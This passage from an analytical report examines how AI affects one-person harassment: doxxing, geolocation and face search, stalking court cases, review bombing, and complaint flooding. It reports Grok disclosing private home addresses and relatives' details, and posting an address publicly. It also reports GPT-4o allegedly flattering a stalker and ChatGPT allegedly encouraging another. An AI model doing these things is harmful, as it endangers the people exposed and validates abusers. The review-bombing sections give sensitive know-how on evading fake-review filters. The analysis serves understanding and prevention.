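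The risk depends on how accurately a photograph can be located. *VeilLens* (2026), which tests ways of protecting photographs, uses five thresholds from 0.5 km to 100 km and treats any guess within 10 km as a privacy failure. That standard is sensible for someone hiding which city they live in, but a guess within 10 km is far from identifying a home. Even a guess within 1 km leaves an area of about 3.1 square kilometres, which contains nearly 16,000 residents in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre. A photograph alone therefore seldom leads to an address. But 16,000 people is a much smaller pool than the 89,000 accounts in the Hacker News test, and a harasser who also knows the target's profession and approximate age may not need much more information.

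Face search takes a picture of an unknown person and looks for other pictures of the same face. Commercial services had indexed photographs from across the web before LLMs could help identify people, so a harasser with a snapshot of a stranger might already have found a captioned team photo or a work profile. AI agents can also follow each result and compare it with other evidence. Lookalikes cause the same problem as the unfindable accounts above. If a face-matching system wrongly matched one face in a million (an invented rate), a search of 100 million faces would return about 100 wrong people, along with the right one if that person was there at all. An agent might rule out most of the wrong people, or it might build a convincing but false case that one of them is the person in the picture.

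### Data brokers and chatbots

Long before AI, a harasser who knew an American's name could buy their home address cheaply. Data brokers collect and sell personal information, and some specialise in people search. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the US privacy group EPIC, explains that these firms copy public records, link them to a named person and sell the result, often for a few dollars or even cents and rarely with a serious check on the buyer. Abusive people have used these firms for decades to find victims, some of whom they then assaulted or murdered. A broker's customer needs a name and maybe an approximate age, whereas someone seeking the paper records had to know roughly where the target lived, visit a government office and perhaps wait.

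AI therefore changes this step much less than it changes deanonymization. A chatbot may save a few minutes and a few dollars, and someone who has never heard of data brokers may think to ask one. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Dupré, December 2025) reports on a test in which Futurism journalists asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Ten answers gave the correct current home address, seven gave an old one and four gave a workplace. In a dozen cases, Grok returned details of other people, often lists of namesakes with their supposed addresses. It flatly declined only once. It also gave phone numbers and the names and addresses of relatives without being asked. Someone who went to the address Grok gave would often have found a stranger there, since new residents have presumably moved into many of the old addresses.

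ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests from the journalists. A month later, Sherman got the same refusals, and one from Meta AI. But when he asked where else he might look, Gemini named several people-search websites. The journalists' screenshots show a data broker credited as the source of at least some of Grok's addresses. A chatbot's refusal leaves the address on sale, but chatbots would have far fewer addresses to repeat if brokers stopped selling them.

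### Finding and publishing

All these tests measure finding information about people. Doxxing also requires publishing it, which can do a different kind of harm. A stalker who wants to wait outside someone's house has no reason to publish the address and may prefer to keep it secret. Someone who publishes it lets any stranger who sees it act on it, and can't take it back.

Publishing never took much time or skill. Exposing an anonymous critic used to take hours of research and a minute of posting, so AI speeds it up in much the same way as the formal complaint in the earlier speed-up table. AI saves very little time when the target is a named neighbour whose address a broker already sells.

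Grok can combine the two steps because it answers questions publicly on the social network X. Shortly before the test of 33 names, Futurism reported that Grok had posted what it presented as the home address of Dave Portnoy, the founder of the sports media company Barstool Sports. According to the report, the house may not be Portnoy's, in which case Grok gave a huge audience a stranger's address under a controversial man's name. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental body's database of AI failures, classes Grok's disclosures as an incident that has caused harm rather than a potential hazard.

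In early 2026, according to CyberScoop, Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had worked under a stage name since 2012. She said her legal name had not been public before and that other AI scrapers had since spread her details across the internet.

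## Stalking and personal harassment with AI

Stalking consists of repeated contact, so a tool that saves a few minutes each time could save a stalker many hours over a year. In recent court cases, stalkers have used AI in three ways. Some used it to produce extra material, such as fake photographs or long documents. At least one used it to impersonate his victim so that strangers would contact her and do some of the harassing for him. Others asked a chatbot for advice and approval. Approval doesn't increase how much a stalker can do in an hour, as the other two uses do, but it may affect how long the stalker keeps going.

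### Fake images in the Florence case

From 2008 to 2024, James Florence, an IT professional from Massachusetts, harassed women he knew. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced in April 2025 that he had pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. He had used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms to impersonate his victims and post thousands of fake pornographic images of them. That July a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*, 2025). These figures don't separate the images he made with AI from those he edited by hand.

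The most detailed count concerns one victim, a university professor. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* reports that, according to the arrest affidavit, Florence posted 128 images of her a total of 687 times in just over a year, on a forum for shaming women. Some were fake nudes that he allegedly made with Photoshop and with "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into nudes. The facts Florence later admitted in court don't include either number, so both remain allegations.

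If the numbers are right, Florence posted fewer than two images a day and used each image about five times. As an invented example, suppose a fake takes an hour in an image editor and each post takes five minutes. Even if all 128 images were fakes, making and posting them would take 185 hours, or about three and a half hours a week. An app that makes a fake in one minute would cut the total to 59 hours, nearly all of it posting, so he could have posted about three times as much in the same time. But three and a half hours a week fits easily around a full-time job, so he probably wasn't short of time.

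Florence had also produced a similar amount before the apps existed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which he accepted as true, describes a Flickr account from 2010 with more than 112 images of another victim. By 2013 he was putting victims' faces on other women's bodies and running fake MySpace and Facebook accounts in the victims' names.

Florence also did much of the rest manually. He stole victims' underwear, photographed one woman from behind without her knowledge, and broke into accounts. He searched Google for one victim's name about 1,100 times over six years. He already automated some of his monitoring with ordinary software, using a data-aggregating website to set up alerts for changes to two other victims' biographical details. He had the skill to do all this without AI, having worked for ten years at a government-funded research laboratory.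 Someone who couldn't use an image editor would gain much more from a nudify app than he did.

### One offender and many victims

Faking images by hand is a non-scalable attack in Herley's sense, because the second victim takes as long as the first. With an app, each further victim takes only a photograph and about a minute. Offenders who use AI might therefore target more people, or move from one to the next faster.

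AI may have raised the output of James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio. In April 2026 he became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing intimate images, real or AI-generated, without the subject's consent. Hoodline's *Columbus Man First To Fall Under New Take It Down Law* (2026), a local news site's summary of court records, reports that he harassed at least six women and several children. He made pornographic AI videos between December 2024 and June 2025 and sent them to the victims' coworkers. Florence, by comparison, had at least seven victims over 16 years. But two offenders are too few to show a trend, and Florence often harassed several women at once.

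Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Those numbers don't measure what he did with the tools. He also phoned, texted and left voicemails. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he created more than 700 images for posting to a child abuse website. Investigators found over 3,000 images on his devices, some real and some AI-generated, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

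Only some of the 700 images showed people Strahler was stalking, because the total includes animated characters. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reports that 23 of the AI-generated images he uploaded allegedly depicted one woman and her mother. The horror for that woman hardly depends on the number of images, but a patient person could have made 23 by hand. In September 2026 a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026). The sentence also covers his crimes involving children.

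AI speeds up making images far more than sending them. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes an FBI affidavit that accuses Simon Tuck of using Grok to generate about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled someone he knew. As described there, the affidavit does not mention him sending the videos to anyone. If he kept them to himself, they did not increase the number of times he contacted anyone.

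The harassment that reached the woman's husband allegedly included death threats, a false emergency call that sent police to the family's home, and anonymous reports to his employer that he abused children and took drugs. Tuck also allegedly told a funeral home that the man would soon be dead. According to the FBI, Grok wrote a complaint about the husband that was sent to his employer. An LLM could shorten that task, but the other alleged acts needed only a telephone or a few typed lines. Court Watch's reporters say that apart from the AI, the alleged conduct resembles other harassment cases they have covered.

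Other prosecutions involve fake sexual images. Joshua Stilman of Michigan pleaded guilty to cyberstalking with AI-generated pornography, and an FBI official quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice called the technology an amplifier of the offence. In June 2026 a New York man appeared in court on federal charges of harassing a Georgia college student for months. WDEF's *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026) reports that he allegedly used racist messages as well as fake images.

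### The reports in Doe v. OpenAI

The clearest claim that AI increased a stalker's output comes from a civil lawsuit. In April 2026 a San Francisco woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. Her lawyers' complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), contains allegations, which a complaint cannot prove, and does not include OpenAI's response.

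Doe alleges that after she ended the relationship, the man used GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to write dozens of psychological reports about her. They imitated clinical assessments, with scoring tables, technical vocabulary and an invented citation style. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. He allegedly sent reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. According to the complaint, GPT-4o let him produce long, authoritative-looking documents "at a volume and speed that would not otherwise have been possible".

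The claim about volume is weaker than it sounds. Doe told OpenAI in November 2025 that the abuse had gone on for seven months. If "dozens" means 36 reports, the harasser produced a little over one a week. At four hours each, the time assumed for a formal complaint in the earlier speed-up table, writing them without AI would have taken 144 hours, or about five hours a week. A determined man could find that time, and this one seems to have had plenty. In an email that the complaint quotes, he credited ChatGPT's favourable view of him to "thousands of hours" of input, much of it apparently about a cure for sleep apnoea that he believed he had discovered.

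The reports probably depended more on skill, since few people can imitate the language and layout of a clinical assessment. A colleague who would delete an angry email from an ex-boyfriend might read a scored report to the end. Once the harasser had a report, he could send it to everyone on a list with almost no extra effort. Doe similarly describes the harassment as different in kind from ordinary harassment and much harder to contain.

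Doe acknowledges in a footnote to her complaint that she has no direct access to the man's conversations with ChatGPT, so she bases her account on the documents and emails he sent and on how he behaved. OpenAI's logs could show how long each report took, how much of it he wrote himself, and how many reports he never sent.

The man's alleged harassment included threatening voicemails and a text asking who was going to kill her, neither of which required AI. According to the complaint, police arrested him in January 2026, prosecutors charged him with four felonies, and he was then found incompetent to stand trial. OpenAI had earlier suspended and restored his ChatGPT account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered in April that the account stay blocked. The order came early in the lawsuit and doesn't settle whether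 Doe's allegations are true.

### Volumes in court cases

The table converts the volumes in these cases into rough rates and adds the Toronto campaign and the case of Percy Bryant for comparison. Prosecutors said Bryant called his victim about 600 times in one week, according to KIRO 7's *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026).

| Case | Volume | Approximate rate |
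|---|---|---|
| Bryant | 600 calls in one week | 86 a day |
| Toronto campaign | 12,000 posts in two years | 16 a day |
| Strahler | More than 700 images, if made in the seven months of the AI videos | 3 a day |
| Florence, one victim | 687 posts in just over a year (alleged) | Under 2 a day |
| Doe's former boyfriend | Dozens of reports in seven months (alleged) | 1 or 2 a week |

The two fastest rates come from telephone calls and from a campaign that began before ChatGPT existed. The comparison is crude, since a call may take seconds and a clinical-style report takes hours by hand. Bryant's rate also comes from a single week, presumably an unusually bad one, while the others are averages over months. Prosecutors count what they need to prove a crime, so the real totals may be higher. Still, one person working by hand could have produced the volume recorded in any of the table's AI cases.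 In these cases AI seems to have changed what the harassers could make more than how often they made contact.

### Chatbots that pose as the victim

Impersonation is a better example of harassment that continues without the harasser's involvement. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, Florence created at least three chatbots with the professor's name and picture on two websites where users build characters for other people to talk to. On such sites, the creator writes a description of the character, and an LLM uses it to answer every visitor. According to 404 Media, Florence's descriptions included the professor's date of birth, home address, job and hobbies, her husband's name and employment, and the date of her mother's death. If a visitor asked where she lived, the chatbot could give her real address and invite the visitor over.

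Florence had to write each description only once. After that, a chatbot could talk to several visitors at the same time, even while he was asleep or at work. Suppose 20 people a day each talked to one for 15 minutes. The 20 is invented, because the statement of facts gives no number, and the real figure could be much lower or higher. A human impersonator would need five hours a day to hold those conversations. Florence had automated both the writing and the sending in the earlier calculation, so his own hours no longer limited the number of conversations.

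A false profile also works while its author is away. In late 2017 Florence posted a Craigslist advertisement for casual sex that appeared to come from the professor, and he created a sexual profile of another victim that listed her real home address. But a profile can't answer questions, so keeping a stranger interested requires writing back, which the chatbot took over.

The chatbot may have been less convincing than a false profile. Visitors to a character website know they are talking to software and may assume that the character and her address are made up, whereas someone who answers a personal advertisement expects to find a real woman. According to a copy of a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, one of the chatbots introduced the professor to visitors as someone to seduce, which makes it look like a game. Each conversation with the chatbot was therefore probably less likely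 to send a stranger to her door, but the chatbot could hold far more conversations.

She received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from unknown senders, and some people threatened to circulate her images unless she sent them sexual pictures. But Florence had posted her phone number, email addresses and home address on public websites, so nobody can tell how many of them found her through the chatbots. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told the Guardian that people have always harassed and extorted others but that Florence's tools made the damage much worse. His opinion is informed, but it concerns the whole case, and the chatbots were only one of the tools Florence used.

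An arrest can also achieve less when strangers are involved. When a judge jailed Atas in Toronto, the posts nearly stopped. But after Florence had been in custody for ten months, the Justice Department reported that many of his victims were still getting threatening messages from people who had seen his material. Some of the false accounts were still online in February 2025, and Twitter had refused a request to remove one of them. Harassment that relies on strangers can therefore continue after the harasser loses access to a computer. This was already true of posts and profiles, but a chatbot can also keep replying to people who find it, and an agent could go looking for them.

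### Encouragement in the Dadig case

Brett Dadig, a podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, stalked women he had mostly met at gyms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) describes a campaign against 11 women in five states between May and November 2025. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, followed them, posted their pictures and locations, and threatened them in messages and on his podcast. When businesses banned him in one city, he moved to another. He pleaded guilty in March 2026. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him in October to nearly four years in prison.

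The case became known for its link to ChatGPT. Ward reports in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* that Dadig said the chatbot had encouraged him to continue. The Justice Department's account of the plea mentions a chatbot only as a source of advice, and doesn't describe one writing his threats, finding his victims or sending anything.

Nothing in that account suggests that AI helped Dadig do more in a day. He reached his eleven victims, a large number for one stalker, by travelling from gym to gym. ChatGPT can't do the physical parts of stalking, such as following a woman home from work or driving to Ohio. If a stalker spends 90% of a campaign travelling, waiting and recording podcasts, then by Amdahl's law AI would raise his output by only 11%, even if it did everything else instantly.

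Encouragement could still increase the total harm. Someone who harasses for six months instead of giving up after three, at the same pace, does twice as much harm even if the chatbot saves him no time. Stamina is one of the limits described at the start, and the chatbot would be adding to it. This is plausible because developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Doe notes in her complaint that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become too flattering. She alleges that the same model accepted her former boyfriend's delusions and portrayed her as the abuser, so her claims concern encouragement as well as the extra material.

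Nobody knows when a particular stalker would have stopped without a chatbot's encouragement, so it is hard to show that the encouragement prolonged the campaign. Dadig's statement, as reported in the indictment, suggests that he felt encouraged, but not that he would have stopped without the chatbot. He also continued after gyms banned him and two women obtained protection orders against him, which suggests that his persistence didn't depend on the chatbot's approval.

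### British research on chatbots and abuse

In Britain, an AI "girlfriend" also encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail before he set out to kill the Queen with a crossbow, though his case did not involve stalking. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, cites the case and sorts the abuse into four types. In chatbot-driven abuse, the chatbot starts the abuse, for example by sending its user unwanted sexual messages. In chatbot-enabled abuse, it gives a user advice, tools or encouragement to harm someone else. The other two types are abusive role-play and answers that make abuse seem normal.

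Chatbot-enabled abuse, in which a chatbot advises the abuser, is the type most relevant to a lone harasser. McGlynn and colleagues consider it markedly more dangerous than older technology-assisted abuse because a chatbot can give detailed stalking or surveillance advice tailored to the user's situation. They also argue that it moves people from curiosity to abuse more quickly. Florence's case doesn't fit the definitions neatly. His chatbots did more than advise him, since they dealt with strangers directly, but they acted on his instructions, so the abuse wasn't chatbot-driven either.

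From November 2025 to March 2026, the researchers reviewed existing studies and company policies, interviewed 15 experts from women's organisations, the technology industry, and law and regulation, and discussed a draft with people from the same fields at an online workshop. Of more than 2,300 studies they screened, only 12 dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six of the 12 covered only Replika, a companion chatbot, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier. The researchers didn't interview victims, because five months was too short to do so safely, and drew instead on support organisations and published testimony.

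These methods suit a report meant to map kinds of abuse and gaps in the law. They can't show how often chatbots help stalkers or whether stalkers who use chatbots harass people more. Testing the claim about faster escalation would require comparing stalkers who used a chatbot with similar people who didn't. McGlynn and colleagues cite a United Nations study in which 23.8% of women in public life said they had experienced AI-assisted online violence. That figure counts victims, so it could reflect a few very active offenders or many who each did a little.

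The Suzy Lamplugh Trust, which runs a British stalking helpline, has found that every case reported to it now involves both online and offline behaviour. AI can write the messages and impersonate the victim, but the stalkers in those cases still spend time on what they do in person.

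## Review bombing by one person

A single harasser can do a lot of damage to a restaurant or a builder with online reviews, because so many customers check the star rating first. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, cites research in which reviews weighed heavily in the decisions of about 70% of consumers. How far one person can lower a rating depends on how the platform calculates it and how many reviews the business already has.

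### How few reviews it takes

Google uses the plain average of all the ratings it publishes for a business. If a business has n reviews averaging a, then k new one-star reviews change the average to

(na + k) / (n + k)

Setting this equal to a lower rating, t, and solving for k gives the number of one-star reviews needed to reach it:

k = n(a − t) / (t − 1)

If a business has 50 reviews averaging 4.6 stars, 10 one-star reviews lower its average to 4.0. The 50 reviews total 30 stars more than a 4.0 average requires, and each one-star review offsets 3 of those. With 1,000 reviews at the same average, the same drop takes 200 one-star reviews.

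| Existing reviews, averaging 4.6 | One-star reviews to reach 4.0 | One-star reviews to reach 3.5 | Five-star reviews to get from 4.0 back to 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 50 | 10 | 22 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 440 | 1,800 |

Recovery takes nine five-star reviews for each one-star review in the attack, because a one-star review is 3.6 stars below the old average and a five-star review is only 0.4 above it. Reviews from ordinary customers restore the rating even more slowly. If the next 50 customers give the same ratings as the first 50 did, the average rises from 4.0 to just under 4.3.

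Small and new businesses are therefore easy targets. One angry person with one real account can lower the rating of a café with five reviews by 0.6 of a star without using AI.

### Recency and verified purchases

Other platforms weight their averages. Amazon and Trustpilot both give more weight to newer reviews, and Amazon also gives more weight to reviews from people who bought the product. Neither company publishes its exact weights, so this table uses invented ones for the same business with 50 reviews averaging 4.6.

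| How the platform counts | Rating after 10 one-star reviews | One-star reviews to reach 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.0 | 10 |
| Existing reviews count half | 3.6 | 5 |
| Unverified reviews count a quarter | 4.4 | 40 |
| Both | 4.3 | 20 |

When a site gives recent reviews more weight, a burst of fake reviews lowers the rating more at first, but the effect fades as the reviews age. Under a plain average, fake reviews count in full for as long as they stay up.

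Verification helps much more, but only where the platform handles the sale. Amazon can check whether a reviewer bought a kettle, but Google usually can't check whether a reviewer ate at a restaurant or hired a plumber, so the local businesses with the fewest reviews also tend to have the least protection.

One of Amazon's rules gives LLMs a small role in lowering a product's rating. On the company's forum for sellers, a moderator called SEAmod quotes a help page saying that a star rating from someone without a verified purchase doesn't count until the person adds text, an image or a video. Ten one-star ratings from such accounts, with nothing added, would leave the product at 4.6. Adding a paragraph to each could lower the score, and an LLM can write all ten paragraphs in seconds.

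### What an LLM adds and what it can't supply

Platforms generally let each account review a business only once, so the number of accounts becomes the limit in the earlier formula for daily output almost immediately.

Suppose a fake review takes five minutes to write and two to post. Ten of them take 70 minutes by hand, and anyone with a grudge could find that much time before 2022. An LLM that writes thirty times faster cuts this to about 22 minutes. For the business with 1,000 reviews, the 200 fakes take 23 hours by hand and about seven with an LLM, but the harasser also needs 200 accounts. AI therefore makes little difference against the small businesses that are easiest to hurt. It saves more time against larger ones, but writing the reviews probably wasn't the main obstacle to attacking them.

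Variety may matter more than speed, because filters catch repeated text. A harasser posting forty fake reviews of a dentist can use an LLM to give each supposed patient a different appointment, complaint and way of spelling. An LLM can also easily add the detail that platforms look for. Yelp reports that in 2025 it improved its software's ability to spot reviews without enough detail about the customer's experience.

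AI can't supply accounts with years of ordinary use behind them, purchase records or separate devices, and platforms now rely heavily on signals of this kind. Amazon says its models examine data including an account's links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history. In NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*, Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, said the company's system increasingly depends less on a review's text and more on how someone posts it, including sudden spikes in submissions and attempts to hide an internet address.

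These signals have limits, since a platform can't simply reject newcomers. According to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026), more than 23 million people wrote their first Trustpilot review in 2025, and those first reviews made up about a third of the 70 million that Trustpilot received. Platforms also miss patterns that look obvious afterwards. The British consumer group Which? found a business with a Trustpilot score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, even though 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else. Trustpilot had already put a warning on that business for misleading behaviour. If the business could still keep its score, ten hostile reviews from new accounts might well survive too.

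### Telling AI-written reviews from human ones

People can't reliably recognise an AI-written review by reading it. Balázs Kovács, a professor at Yale, gave GPT-4 Turbo some restaurant reviews from 2019, before such models were widely available, and asked it to write new ones for the same restaurants, with typos and other human quirks. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, 301 people took part in two experiments. In the first, they sorted a mixture of 100 real and 100 AI-written reviews and were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Kovács's paper, *The Turing test of online reviews*, reports that participants often mistook AI-written reviews for real ones and real ones for AI-written, even when they could earn money for accuracy.

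Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, found the same for product reviews. People correctly judged whether a review was real or fake 50.8% of the time, and LLMs did no better and sometimes worse. The LLMs tended to accept reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length. People were suspicious of praise and did especially badly with fake negative reviews. That weakness matters more for review bombing, because a reader who has learned to distrust gushing five-star reviews may still believe an invented story about food poisoning.

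Accuracy close to 50% would barely help a moderator find AI-written reviews on a real platform. If 11% of reviews were AI-written and a moderator judged both AI-written and human-written reviews with 50.8% accuracy, only about 11% of the reviews they flagged would be AI-written, about the same as if they had picked at random.

Purpose-built classifiers may do better. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained to find AI-written reviews performed well where people struggled, but also studies in which detectors failed on text from an unfamiliar LLM. Detectors of AI text have this trouble in general, and a platform never knows which model a harasser used. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without trustworthy purchase verification are now open to mechanised fraud. This seems right about the text of reviews, but it leaves out the account and device signals that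 platforms also use.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a review is fake. Foley told CNBC, whose report NBC DFW carried, that most AI-written reviews on Tripadvisor aren't fake, because ordinary travellers use AI to polish accounts of real trips. A harasser can also write a fake review by hand. A business owner's best evidence against a false review is often a factual error, such as a mention of a dish the restaurant has never served, but other readers can't notice it.

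### What the platforms remove

The large review platforms publish removal figures, but each counts something different. Samantaray's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (2026) gives Google's figures, and NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports Trustpilot's. Amazon, Yelp and Tripadvisor (2025) released their own. Tripadvisor publishes only every two years, so its latest figures are for 2024.

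| Platform | Year | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 2025 | Reviews blocked or removed for breaking any policy | Over 292 million, with over 1 billion published |
| Amazon | 2025 | Suspected fakes blocked | "Hundreds of millions" |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | Fake reviews removed | 7.8 million of 70 million submitted |
| Yelp | 2025 | Reviews that staff removed, including those lost when staff closed an account | About 2.4 million of 22 million |
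| Tripadvisor | 2024 | Reviews judged fraudulent | 2.7 million of 31.1 million |

The Google and Yelp figures include reviews that broke other rules, so they overstate the number of fakes caught. Yelp's software did not recommend another 17% of reviews, some of which may be fake and many of which are probably just unhelpful. Amazon checks reviews before they appear, so its figure counts attempts that customers never saw. All of these figures leave out the fakes that the platforms missed, which they cannot count.

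Most of the totals are rising. Trustpilot's grew by 73% in a year, from 4.5 million fake reviews removed in 2024, and Google's grew by about 22%, from the 240 million given in its *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*. Trustpilot warns that "bad actors" are using AI to scale up, but the increases aren't necessarily due to AI. Tripadvisor's total more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, which Foley attributed to better detection, a stricter policy on reviews that businesses reward, and a growing number of submissions. The other platforms' totals could have risen for similar reasons.

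Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews (2.3% of submissions) that its systems flagged as suspected AI writing in 2025, and Tripadvisor removed 214,000 (0.7%) in 2024. Both companies prohibit AI-written reviews even from honest customers, so these numbers don't measure malice.

Google also restricted fewer accounts, over 782,000 in 2025 compared with over 900,000 the year before, while removing more reviews. The published totals don't show how many people were responsible, so they can't establish whether each offender posted more. Many of the removed reviews presumably came from accounts that Google never restricted, and one person may control several accounts.

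### Paid praise and crowds

Most fake reviews are flattering. Osborne describes sellers who offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews, often through Facebook, and websites that coordinate people or bots to write them. On Tripadvisor in 2024, "boosting", in which a business or its associates post praise, made up 54% of fraudulent reviews, "member fraud" 39% and paid reviews 4.8%. The remaining category, vandalism, therefore made up about 2%, or roughly 60,000 reviews that year. Malicious attacks on businesses would belong there, although some may be counted as member fraud.

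That is a small share of the fraud on one travel site, and it includes attacks by competitors as well as by people with grudges. Foley said people wrongly assume that vandalism accounts for most fake reviews. Even so, ten such reviews out of a total of 2.7 million can seriously harm a guesthouse that has only fifty.

Crowds can also flood a business with reviews, usually after it appears in the news or in a viral post. Yelp placed more than 1,190 alerts on American business pages in 2025 after publicity brought in reviews that didn't reflect first-hand experience. It placed another 266 where the publicity involved an accusation of discrimination or where the business was the victim of discrimination. These alerts led to the removal of more than 80,000 reviews, or about 55 per alert. If all 55 were one-star reviews, they would lower the rating of the business with 50 reviews from 4.6 to 2.7.

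A lone harasser would need 55 working accounts to imitate an average crowd. Each person in a crowd already has an account with its own device and history, so the signals that expose a single attacker don't expose a crowd, but the timing of its reviews does. Yelp looks for unusual spikes and may temporarily stop all posting on the page, which suits a surge of hundreds of reviews better than an attack of ten.

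Some reviews from a crowd also deserve to stay up. Rutgers' *Not All “Review Bombing” Is Bad for Business* describes a study by Will Payne, a geographer, which found that strict moderation on sites such as Yelp can remove reasonable opinions and cultural context that customers use to decide where to spend their money. That defence hardly applies when one person poses as forty customers, because all forty reviews reflect only that person's opinion.

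### Single attackers and extortion

The Toronto campaign is a documented case of one person posting in bulk without an LLM, partly on consumer complaint sites. Yelp's figures also offer weak evidence of single-source posting. In 2025 the company placed 363 alerts on pages where it had found many suspicious reviews from one internet address, or from people who might belong to a review-trading group. But those reviews were positive, which suggests owners promoting their own businesses rather than enemies attacking them.

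Extortion is the best-known way to make money from fake negative reviews. The extortionist posts one-star reviews of a small business and demands payment to remove them. Ten fakes take perhaps an hour to write and post, but the owner needs 90 five-star reviews to undo them. Those could take years to collect, so the owner might pay.

In its April 2026 announcement, Google treats this as a new kind of scam. Samantaray writes that the company's systems now detect the scam's typical patterns and stop suspicious reviews before they go live. When a sudden spike of spam gets through, Google removes the fakes, pauses new reviews, alerts the owner and puts up a banner telling customers why. The pause protects the rating but also blocks reviews from real customers, so an attacker can still interrupt a business's reviews for a while. PPC Land, a marketing news site, observes that most owners never see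 this enforcement directly and notice mainly the attacks that get past it.

Samantaray mentions AI only as part of Google's defences and does not say whether the extortionists use it, or whether they work alone or in gangs. AI use in these scams is therefore an assumption, but a reasonable one, because an LLM is more useful to an extortionist than to somebody with a grudge. Somebody who hates one dentist needs ten reviews from ten accounts, while an extortionist can use the same ten accounts to threaten a hundred dentists, which takes 1,000 different reviews. At the seven minutes per review assumed above, writing and posting them by hand would take 117 hours, compared with 36 hours with an LLM. However, the same ten accounts would appear together on a hundred pages, and platforms search for such links between accounts.

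### Laws on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had a rule on fake reviews since October 2024. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) summarises it as a ban on six practices, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The practices include writing, selling or buying fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and suppressing honest criticism.

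The ban on writing fake reviews applies to businesses, which the rule defines to include individuals only if they sell products or services. It therefore covers a rival restaurant owner who posts as an unhappy diner and a freelancer who sells one-star reviews. It does not appear to cover a former employee or an angry neighbour who sells nothing, however many reviews they post and whether or not an LLM wrote them.

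British law leaves a similar gap because its ban on fake reviews applies only to traders. The ban took effect in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which treats fake reviews as an unfair commercial practice. Since 2022, the EU's amended Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned traders from submitting false reviews to promote products. Both laws exist mainly to protect shoppers from dishonest sellers. A business with a malicious critic has to rely on other law, such as defamation, harassment or, if the critic demands money, blackmail.

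The British act may still help such a business indirectly. As Business Quarter explains, companies that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate measures to prevent and remove prohibited ones. Because this duty falls on the platform, it can cover a false review even when the act doesn't reach the private person who wrote it. What is reasonable presumably depends on the platform's size and how well it detects such reviews. European authorities have also begun to act against platforms. In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the decision and said it would appeal.

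Perversely, this gap means a private person can post ten fake one-star reviews without breaking any of these consumer rules, but the owner of the business in the first example would break all of them by responding with 90 fake five-star reviews.

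## Flooding institutions and courts with complaints

Schools, councils and courts mostly can't ignore a complaint, because the law or their own procedures require somebody to read it, decide whether it has any basis and reply. A complaint also creates work for the person it names. A teacher accused of negligence may need to find old records, write a statement and attend a hearing. Ignoring even an absurd accusation is risky when the people deciding on it know neither side.

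Unlike a review bomber, a complainant doesn't need false accounts, because one person can send ten complaints under their own name. A harasser can also send one letter to several bodies at once, and the accused may have to answer each of them. In Tes' *Schools face ‘unsustainable’ rise in AI-generated complaints* (2025), Lawrence Foley, who runs a group of ten English schools, describes parents going directly to the schools inspectorate and to the Teaching Regulation Agency, which can ban teachers from the profession. The Department for Education and other bodies then ask the schools for assurances, which "really multiplies the workload".

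Formal complaints also gained the most from an LLM in the earlier speed-up table, with 19 times the output.
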